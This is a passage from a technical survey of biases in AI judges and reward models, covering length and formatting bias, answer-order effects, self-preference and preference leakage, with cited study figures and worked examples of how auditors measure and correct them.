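Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled estimate with people's choices on the original pairs, find it off by as much as 24 points, and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This seems too harsh. The estimate is meant to predict the result at equal length, so it is better compared with the last column, where its errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The third row still looks like an over-correction, because the longer, more careful answers beat answers of the same length 59% of the time and the formula removed that advantage.

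In the first column, people strongly preferred the baseline answers to the concise ones, presumably because the concise answers left out things they wanted. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects win rates mainly through the amount of information an answer contains. If so, a win rate at equal length measures only part of what makes an answer good, and adjusting a dataset to match it would teach a model to leave out information.

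### Singhal and colleagues, 2023

*A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), is the classic study of how length bias affects training. It used three datasets, with labels from human annotators (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack) and an automatic rule (RLCD). RLCD's answers came from a model told to be helpful in one answer and unhelpful in the other. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

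WebGPT had the smallest share of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, yet its reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length, at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues then trained language models to maximize the scores and measured the improvement among answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token ranges. This accounted for only 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The reward models gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs. Where the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not it was the preferred one.

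Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of the time, even though those answers were longer. Any length bias the judges had therefore can't fully explain the results, and training for length must have changed something else as well.

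One remedy was to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often for each size of length gap. This pushed the correlation with length slightly below zero on WebGPT and Stack, but it stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets. Still, on Stack, the language model trained with the balanced data wrote shorter answers that the AI judges preferred.

Balancing can over-correct, as the 1,000-pair example shows. It makes longer answers win half the time, but in the example they should win 60% of the time. If an auditor balanced the labels from the judge with no length bias, the longer of two equally good answers would win only 45.6% of the time, so balancing would introduce a bias against longer answers.

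Later studies observed such over-correction in trained models. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, applied balancing to WebGPT. The reward model's error rate rose from 19% to 44% on pairs they classed as length-sensitive and fell from 64% to 37% on the rest. Overall accuracy dropped from 62% to 59%. Their own method, which learns from the prompt how much length should count, reached 63%. However, they sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so in some "length-sensitive" pairs people may simply have preferred the longer answer.

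School mathematics avoids that difficulty because the right answer is known. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong solutions of about 184 words with correct ones of either 171 or 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but often picked it when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, were instead less likely to pick the correct solution when it was long.

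### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting raises the same question as length, and the two tend to occur together. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes by human users of a French government website that compares chatbots. Their regression, which would work equally well on an AI judge's labels, includes a term for each model, like AlpacaEval's, and terms for presentation. When bold text was the only presentation feature included, a lead of one standard deviation in it went with 27% higher odds of winning. That fell to 19% when headers, lists, emojis and code blocks were added, and to 11% when length and vocabulary were added too. For lists, the increase fell from 17% to 7% and then to about 2%, which could be chance. An auditor who tested only for lists would have attributed to them an effect that mostly comes from the whole group of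 features.

It is hard to tell whether adjusting for these features improves a ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability. Adjusting for formatting made the agreement slightly worse on all seven, though every difference was within the margin of error. Good models may format more because structure helps the reader, in which case the adjustment removes credit for part of their skill.

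The main study of format biases in preference data is *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025). In AlpacaEval's comparisons, 43% of the answers that GPT-4 preferred contained bold text, against 17% of those it rejected. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has a stronger bias than people do, but these counts are weak evidence. One answer in every AlpacaEval pair comes from GPT-4, and most models lose to it, so the preferred answers largely reflect how GPT-4 writes. They also say that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis, although in their own data the answers people preferred contained emojis slightly more often than those they rejected (0.73% against 0.62%).

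Their test with counterfactual pairs, 200 for each format, is more convincing. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 87% and the version with a list 76%. A small human check in *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that people favor formatting much less strongly. Two annotators preferred the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time on the same 30 pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure. With so few verdicts, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, but even 70% is far below the rate for those four judges.

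### How small format biases grow

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every pair containing lists from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added pairs that differed only in whether the answer had a list, and labelled the list version as better. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it was 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Ordinary data would probably need more biased pairs to have this effect, because the two answers usually differ in many ways and some pairs would favour the answer without the formatting.

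Even so, ordinary data can be enough to teach a model a bias towards formatting, though counting the formatting in chosen and rejected answers does not by itself predict what a model will learn. Bold text appears in 3.2% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers and 2.6% of its rejected ones, a difference few auditors would notice. If the two answers in a pair use bold independently, the bold answer wins about 55% of the pairs in which only one has it. Yet a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs without removing any formatting chose bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on a version of the same dataset, showed no preference for either.

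Training in rounds makes the bias grow further. In each round, the language model writes new answers, the reward model labels them, and the language model trains on the labeled answers. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain bold text and that each full round of optimization multiplies the odds of bold by 3.3, as in the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.12. If the developer makes the new model the reference after each round, the share with bold rises to 15% after one round, 37% after two and 66% after three.

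Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training, which stops short of the theoretical optimum. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model used bold and lists about as often as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and further rounds increased its use of both. Even the reward model trained without any formatted pairs made a language model use more bold text and lists.

To remove every pair containing bold text or lists, Zhang and colleagues had to discard 57% of the data. The reward model trained on the rest had almost no format bias, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 64% on difficult chat questions and from 83% to 76% on safety questions. They got better results by keeping the data and training the reward model to produce two scores, one tied to the format and one kept independent of it. Using only the independent score removed nearly all the bias without that loss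 of accuracy.

Successfully correcting one bias can still strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The same training without the penalty had neither side effect. They prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, because the difference appears only in what the trained model writes. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward and checking their answers for changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

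## How does the order in which answers are shown affect an AI judge's labels?

An AI judge shows position bias when it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. This bias is easier to isolate than length bias because an auditor can swap two answers without changing a word of either, whereas lengthening an answer usually changes its content. If the judge prefers a different answer after the swap, the quality of the answers cannot explain the change.

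### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order. A pair flips if the judge picks a different answer the second time. The auditor counts the flips and checks whether the judge favoured the answer shown first or the one shown second in those pairs.

Suppose that each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer from model S and one from model T, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. It prefers the same answer both times on 650 pairs, choosing S on 390 of them. Its verdict flips on the other 350, a flip rate of 35%. In 280 of these it picks the answer shown first both times, and in 70 it picks the answer shown second both times. If the judge had no preference for either position, about 175 of the 350 flips would favor the first, with a standard deviation of about 9. The observed 280 is more than eleven standard deviations above that.

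The flip rate alone can mislead, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random also flips. If it picks the same answer 80% of the time whatever the order, two verdicts will still differ in 32% of pairs. Repeating some pairs in the same order measures this random variation. When Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeated 100 pairs this way with four small open-weight judges, no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

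### What a fixed order does to the labels

If the pipeline in the example always shows S first, S wins the 390 pairs where the judge picks S in both orders and the 280 where it picks whichever answer comes first, or 67%. If the pipeline always shows S second, S wins the same 390 and the 70 where the judge picks whichever answer comes second, or 46%. The average over both orders is 56.5%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first dataset gives a gap of 0.71 in favour of S, and one fitted to the second gives a gap of 0.16 in favour of T, although the judge and the answers are the same. If S is the judge's own model, the first dataset will seem to show self-preference.

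Real judges have produced larger swings. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when they came second. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT in the prompt not to let the order affect its judgment.

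Showing answers in a fixed order creates a bias that a model can learn from the labels only if the order is tied to something about the answers. In Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, one model wrote both candidates, so always showing the first candidate first would have favoured one random seed over another, which gives a model nothing to learn.

With a random order, each of the 350 flipped pairs in the example is equally likely to go to S or T. This removes the bias towards one generator, but 35% of the labels are now random, which weakens the preference for S. Although S won 60% of the consistent pairs, its expected share of all pairs is 56.5%, and chance moves that share by only about one percentage point.

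Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out how much is lost. They model the judge's preference for an answer as

log-odds(answer wins) = γ · x + β if it is shown first, and γ · x − β if it is shown second

Here x is the answer's lead in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is the advantage of being shown first. Averaging over both orders removes the bias toward the first answer, but when the answers are nearly equal in quality, the averaged result keeps only about 1 − D² of the judge's sensitivity. D is the first place's share of wins minus the second's when two answers are equally good. If the first of two equally good answers wins 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the sensitivity remains. An answer that would win 55% of the time without the position bias then wins about 52%. The formula closely matched the loss of sensitivity that Liu and colleagues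 measured in 15 real judges.

### Flip rates from 2023 to 2026

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the earliest widely cited figures. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs, but much of this apparent position bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 11% of pairs and the second in 29%.

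When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of answers from Vicuna and ChatGPT, GPT-4 as judge changed its verdict on 46% of the pairs, and ChatGPT as judge did so on 82.5%. Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 judges in their 2024 paper *Judging the Judges* (not the later paper of the same name on formatting). On MT-Bench, the two most consistent judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept their verdict in 82% of pairs, and the least consistent did so in 57%.

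More recent judges do better on average, though they vary widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the swap test on 17 models in spring 2026, using MT-Bench and JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer. These are some of the flip rates:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
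| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Mean of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench and also the most repeatable verdicts when the order stayed the same, so repeatability is not evidence against position bias. Norman and colleagues also report how far the share of wins going to the answer shown first differs from 50%. For nine of the 17 judges, this difference is more than half the flip rate, which would be impossible if every verdict named a winner. Ties probably inflate the difference, so the flip rate is a safer measure of position bias.

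Flip rates can be much higher on more subjective comparisons. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31% of verdicts on average, and 24% for the most consistent judge.

The position a judge favours can also change with the material. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, comparing summaries, favoured the one shown second in 273 of the 329 pairs where order mattered. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that when swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's choice, the model favoured the first position in 97% of cases when comparing how readable school texts were, and in 3% when comparing student essays. An auditor therefore has to measure which position the judge favours on the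 dataset being audited.

Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. Norman and colleagues had turned reasoning off or limited it in most of the models that offer it, so their figures may overstate the problem for those judges. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a model's thinking mode made its verdicts more robust to every bias tested, including position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that long reasoning made performance almost independent of where information appeared, though that study was not specifically about judging. Asking an ordinary model to explain itself first helps less reliably. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), leaving out the explanation reduced the number of extreme differences between the two orders.

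### Several answers in one prompt

Some pipelines show the judge more than two answers at once. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four together. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but four rotations put each answer in each position once. With three answers per prompt, Shi and colleagues counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same winner in all three rotations. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% with two answers to 68% with three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%. Part of the fall comes from the stricter test, since a judge choosing at random would be consistent half the time with two answers and a ninth of the time with three.

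When an AI judge is asked for a complete ranking, the order in which answers are shown can strongly bias the result. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model put the first answer shown in last place in 72.5% of cases in one setting and 4% in another. The researchers had shuffled the answers, so differences in quality cannot explain the 72.5% rate.

Side-by-side scoring also has advantages. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), a small scoring model made better choices on two collections of answers, but worse choices on a third, when it was given four answers in one prompt instead of one at a time. Scoring each answer separately doesn't remove every order effect, because the scoring instructions also have an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed arrangement of those instructions with scores averaged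 over balanced arrangements. The top-ranked answer differed between the two in 21–38% of prompts, even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study.

### Why flips cluster on close pairs

Liu and colleagues' formula also explains which pairs flip. A judge that always gives its more probable verdict picks the first answer unless the second is better by enough to outweigh the head start β. If the difference in quality is too small to outweigh β, the judge picks whichever answer is shown first, so its verdict flips when the order is swapped.

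Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when its scores for the two answers were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale, and were fairly stable when the scores were three or more points apart. In Brocai and Becker's test with school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. For Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 9% and 46%.

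Brocai and Becker conclude that most flips do little harm, because mistakes between nearly equal texts barely affect a ranking. For preference data, this holds only if the order is random, since a fixed order makes the close pairs all bias the model in the same direction. The answers must also be close in quality, and a pair can look close merely because the judge cannot identify the right answer. JudgeBench pairs have a correct answer, so each flip means that one of the two verdicts was wrong. Shaik and colleagues' judges flipped on 32–50% of these pairs.

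Pipelines that sample both answers from one model are likely to produce many pairs of closely matched answers. Zheng and colleagues' test also sampled both answers from one model, which may be why GPT-4 changed its verdict so often when the order was swapped.

### When the dataset did not record the order

Most released preference datasets store a chosen and a rejected answer without recording which was shown first, so position bias cannot be estimated from the labels alone. If S wins 67% of its pairs, S may be better or may always have been shown first.

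If the original judge and prompt are still available and the verdicts are repeatable, the auditor can recover much of the lost information about order by having the judge compare every pair again in both orders. If the judge always picks the first answer in a pair, the stored winner must have been shown first. In the example, if S was always shown first, it will have won all 280 pairs where the judge always picks the first answer and none of the 70 where it always picks the second. If the order was random, S will have won about half of each group. The original order remains unknown for the 650 pairs where the judge picks the same answer in both orders, but it didn't affect their labels.

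Judging the pairs again in only one order can make biased labels look reliable. If the original order was random and the auditor now puts every chosen answer first, the judge in the example will confirm 93% of the labels, although order decided 35% of them. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, has a similar problem. Its standard loader for AI judges puts every chosen answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues describe this problem and shuffled the answers to avoid it.

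Without the original judge, only indirect evidence remains. The pipeline's code may show whether it shuffled the answers. If the dataset includes the judge's explanations, phrases such as "Assistant A's answer is more detailed" can reveal the order in which each pair was shown. Another judge can estimate which pairs are close in quality, but its own bias may favor the opposite position.

### Randomizing, averaging or discarding

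The options compare as follows for the 1,000 pairs in the example:

| Method | Judge calls | Pairs kept | Share won by S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, S first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Random order | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 56.5% |
| Both orders, averaged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 56.5% |
| Both orders, flipped pairs discarded | 2,000 | 650 | 60% |

Randomizing the order of the answers requires no extra calls to the judge, so there is little reason to use a fixed order. The drawback is that when the judge chooses by position, its label is effectively random, and these labels can't be told apart from the others.

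Averaging the verdicts from both orders turns pairs whose label flips with the order into ties, which standard DPO cannot use without a change to its loss. If the judge gives scores, the two answers' averages may still differ. Wang and colleagues compared six scorings in one order with six split evenly between both orders. Using both orders raised GPT-4's agreement with the human majority from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. On 80 questions, those gains are only one or two more correct verdicts.

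Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 shuffled votes per pair, a form of averaging that takes more computation. The votes also put an upper limit on position bias. If order alone had decided a pair, only about 57% of its votes would have matched the majority on average. Overall, 91.9% of votes matched, so order alone can have decided at most about 19% of the pairs.

Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the answer order gives the cleanest labels but uses about three judge calls for every pair kept. It can also remove a large share of the data. *WARP* (2026), a paper on modelling public opinion, counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, which left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties in 46% of comparisons. Discarding also changes the mix of prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs but only 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs, so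 keeping only the consistent pairs would tilt the training set towards mathematics and code.

To make fewer judge calls, the developer can randomize and record the order for every pair but run the swap test on only a sample. With a sample of 200 pairs, the estimated flip rate will usually be within about seven percentage points of the true one. If the flip rate is high, using a better judge may help more than getting a second verdict from the same one. The developer could also request second verdicts only for the pairs most likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues predicted flips from a judge's internal activity during the first verdict. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, their predictor assigned the flipped pair a higher risk 62–85% of the time, but they did not test how many calls this would avoid.

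## Do AI judges favour their own writing and that of related models?

A judge can favour its own text even when the order of the answers is randomized. Developers often use one strong model both to write answers and to compare them, and if that model wins too often, models trained on the dataset learn its quirks along with its strengths. A strong model should win often, though, so self-preference means only the part of a judge's preference for its own text that quality does not justify. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines it similarly, as a judge rating its own text above other texts that people consider equally good.

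Self-preference can bias the labels only if the two answers in a pair have different authors. It could not have affected Banerjee and colleagues' pairs, where one model wrote both candidates, but it may have affected Argilla's check of the Orca pairs.

### The judge-by-generator table

To look for self-preference, an auditor can have several models answer the same prompts and then have each of them judge all the answers. Suppose models A, B and C do this, and every judge compares each answer with the same baseline answer. These are invented win rates against the baseline:

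| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 65% | 45% | 35% |

Each judge in this example adds exactly 10 points to its own answers. The obvious measure of this bias, a judge's rating of its own answers minus its average rating of the others, also picks up real differences in quality. Because A writes the best answers and C the worst, A appears to favour itself by 40 points and B by 10, while C appears to mark itself down by 20.

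An auditor can isolate the bias by adding up the win rates two judges give themselves, subtracting the win rates they give each other, and halving the result. For A and B this is (85 + 60 − 55 − 70) / 2 = 10. Differences in the models' quality and the judges' leniency cancel out. The result is the average of the two judges' biases, and estimating each bias separately requires at least three judges. The calculation assumes that the judges otherwise agree about quality.

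Panickssery and colleagues used a simpler version of this argument. They had two models judge the same pairs of summaries, with each model having written one summary in every pair. The scores the models gave their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one model must have been overrating its own work.

A dataset labelled by a single judge contains only one row of the table. If A is the judge and A's answers win 85% of the time, the auditor can't tell from that row how much of the win rate comes from the quality of A's answers and how much from A's self-preference. To separate the two, the auditor needs a second judge or an outside measure of quality.

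Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, filled in such a table for ten recent models, using scores from 1 to 7 instead of win rates. They fitted a regression with terms for each judge's severity, each generator's quality, and judging one's own work. To exclude the effect of writing style, they had the models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then judge one another's selections. The raw gap between a judge's scores for itself and for others ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. After controlling for severity and quality, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, and it fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

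There is a good reason to drop judges here, although doing so can look like picking a result. A judge that scores everything alike will seem to favour itself if its own work is poor, because the regression predicts a lower score for that work. A regression that kept all ten judges and allowed each its own bias also showed no significant self-preference. The larger limitation is that the judges never saw text written by any of the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they favour their own prose.

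### Known answers and human votes

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena as an outside measure of quality. In the 1,960 pairs where people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time. In the 278 pairs where people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

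That figure is weaker evidence of self-preference than it looks, because GPT-4's answers won so often. If the human votes were wrong in a random 5% of pairs, many of the 278 apparent losses would really be wins, and a judge that always picked the better answer would still show a difference of about 0.36. With errors in 10% of pairs, it would show 0.78. The measure works only if the votes are very reliable or the opponents are of similar strength.

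Questions with a right answer avoid the problem of unreliable votes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models generally gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

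A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be repeating the error it made when solving the problem, in which case it would prefer that answer whoever had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by taking cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replacing the judge's answer with a third model's that was also worse. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the average probability of a vote for the worse answer was 54.1% when the judge had written it and 34.1% when another model had. That leaves 20 points of self-preference, though it was measured on only 20 problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, the control reduced the figure from 35.5% to 0.3%.

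Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control. About half of the individual results were still statistically significant, and the larger Qwen models favoured themselves most consistently. The control may remove a little too much, because it hides part of the bias if some of the substitute answers came from models related to the judge and the judge favours those models too.

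A judge that can't tell which answer is better can also appear to favour itself. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three unrelated models. When paired with Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, favoured itself by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. The paper concludes that larger models are less biased, but random guessing could also produce the smallest model's result. A model that small will rarely beat one with 70 billion parameters. If the panel gave it 8% of the wins and it judged at random, it would give itself about 50% and appear to favour itself by 42 points.

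### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognize it. Given two news summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, but after training on examples from 500 articles both exceeded 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

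This is suggestive, but the training also made the models generally more confident in their choices, which could raise both scores. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their own control and found no self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior. If it favours the style of its predecessors, the GPT summaries it rejected were probably unusually bad.

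Wataoka and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that judges favour text that is predictable to them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if there were two equally likely options. A model's own writing scores low. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, by Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), the median perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on those of other models and 7.04 on answers written by people.

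Wataoka and colleagues tested whether predictability explains judges' preference for their own answers by grouping pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable answer, and several did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so authorship itself seemed to have no additional effect. The main gap in this evidence is that they could not run the test on GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available.

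Chen, Wang and colleagues provide indirect support. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut the self-preference of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining 7.2 points may come from content or from traces of style that survived the rewriting.

Judges' scores also depend on who they are told wrote a text. Chae and colleagues attached the words "your own selection" or "another language model" to selections the judges had scored about equally. The label claiming the judge's own authorship raised scores from all ten judges, by an average of 0.43 points out of 7, and it raised them just as much when it was false. A judge's prompt should therefore never reveal who wrote a text, and an auditor should check for names left in by accident, such as in an answer that begins by identifying the model that wrote it.

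### How the judge's training data matters

Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama judges on different versions of one question-and-answer dataset, then had them compare news summaries. The table shows how much higher the judges scored Llama's summaries than everyone else's, on a scale where 0 means no preference:

| Answers used to train the judge | 8-billion judge | 70-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
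| No extra training | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| From one Llama model | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| From four different models | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| From people | −0.013 | 0.060 |

All versions of a judge read the same summaries, so summary quality cannot explain the differences within a column. The bottom left figure is not necessarily an improvement. After training on human answers, the small judge chose each source's summaries almost exactly half the time, including those written by people, so it may have stopped favouring Llama because it could no longer tell the summaries apart.

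Training two models on the same data also seems to make their preferences more alike. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment, a Llama and a Qwen model trained on the same conversations favoured their own writing by 2.1 and 1.1 points. The versions their makers released, which had different training, favoured their own by 6.1 and 7.6 points.

### Preference leakage

If judges favour familiar text, they should also favour models that have learned to write like them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name. It arises when the model that wrote a student's training data, here called the teacher, is related to the judge. They distinguish three kinds of relation:

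- The teacher and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers built it by training the other further or by training a model on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers, which produced six student models. They started from versions without any instruction training, so that the students would not already have learned from another model. The three teachers then judged the students by comparing their answers to questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

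Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let M(i) be the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The preference leakage score is

½ · [ (W(i, i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j, j) − M(j)) / M(j) ]

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of comparisons against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini was the judge and 44.9% when GPT-4o was, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The mean of the two percentage differences is 18.4%.

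In this case the score is close to the gap between the two judges, 18.3 percentage points. That gap could come from both judges or entirely from one. These are the scores averaged over the two sets of questions, including a later test that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
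| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero means that the two judges gave the students about the same win rates. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are both fair or share a taste that leads them to favour both students over those of other teachers. A small comparison with human verdicts on 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

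The effect weakens as the judge and teacher become less closely related. Using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues found an average score of 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model. When the teacher was itself a student of the judge, the score was 19.3% with the original prompts and 22.3% with new ones, so the preference persisted through two rounds of training. The score was 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it was an older relative, such as GPT-3.5. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that handle images as well as text, offers some further support. It found positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would show positive bias about 7% of the time.

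Mixing in other data weakens the effect but does not remove it. Li and colleagues replaced some of the teacher's answers with human writing or with answers from many models, keeping the total at 30,000 answers. The score rose with the teacher's share of the data, from 10% upwards, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

Smaller students tended to score higher, but the trend was not consistent. Among Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. Among Qwen 2.5 students, it rose from 31.1% at half a billion to 35.4% at three billion, then fell to 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up frequent superficial features, such as formatting.

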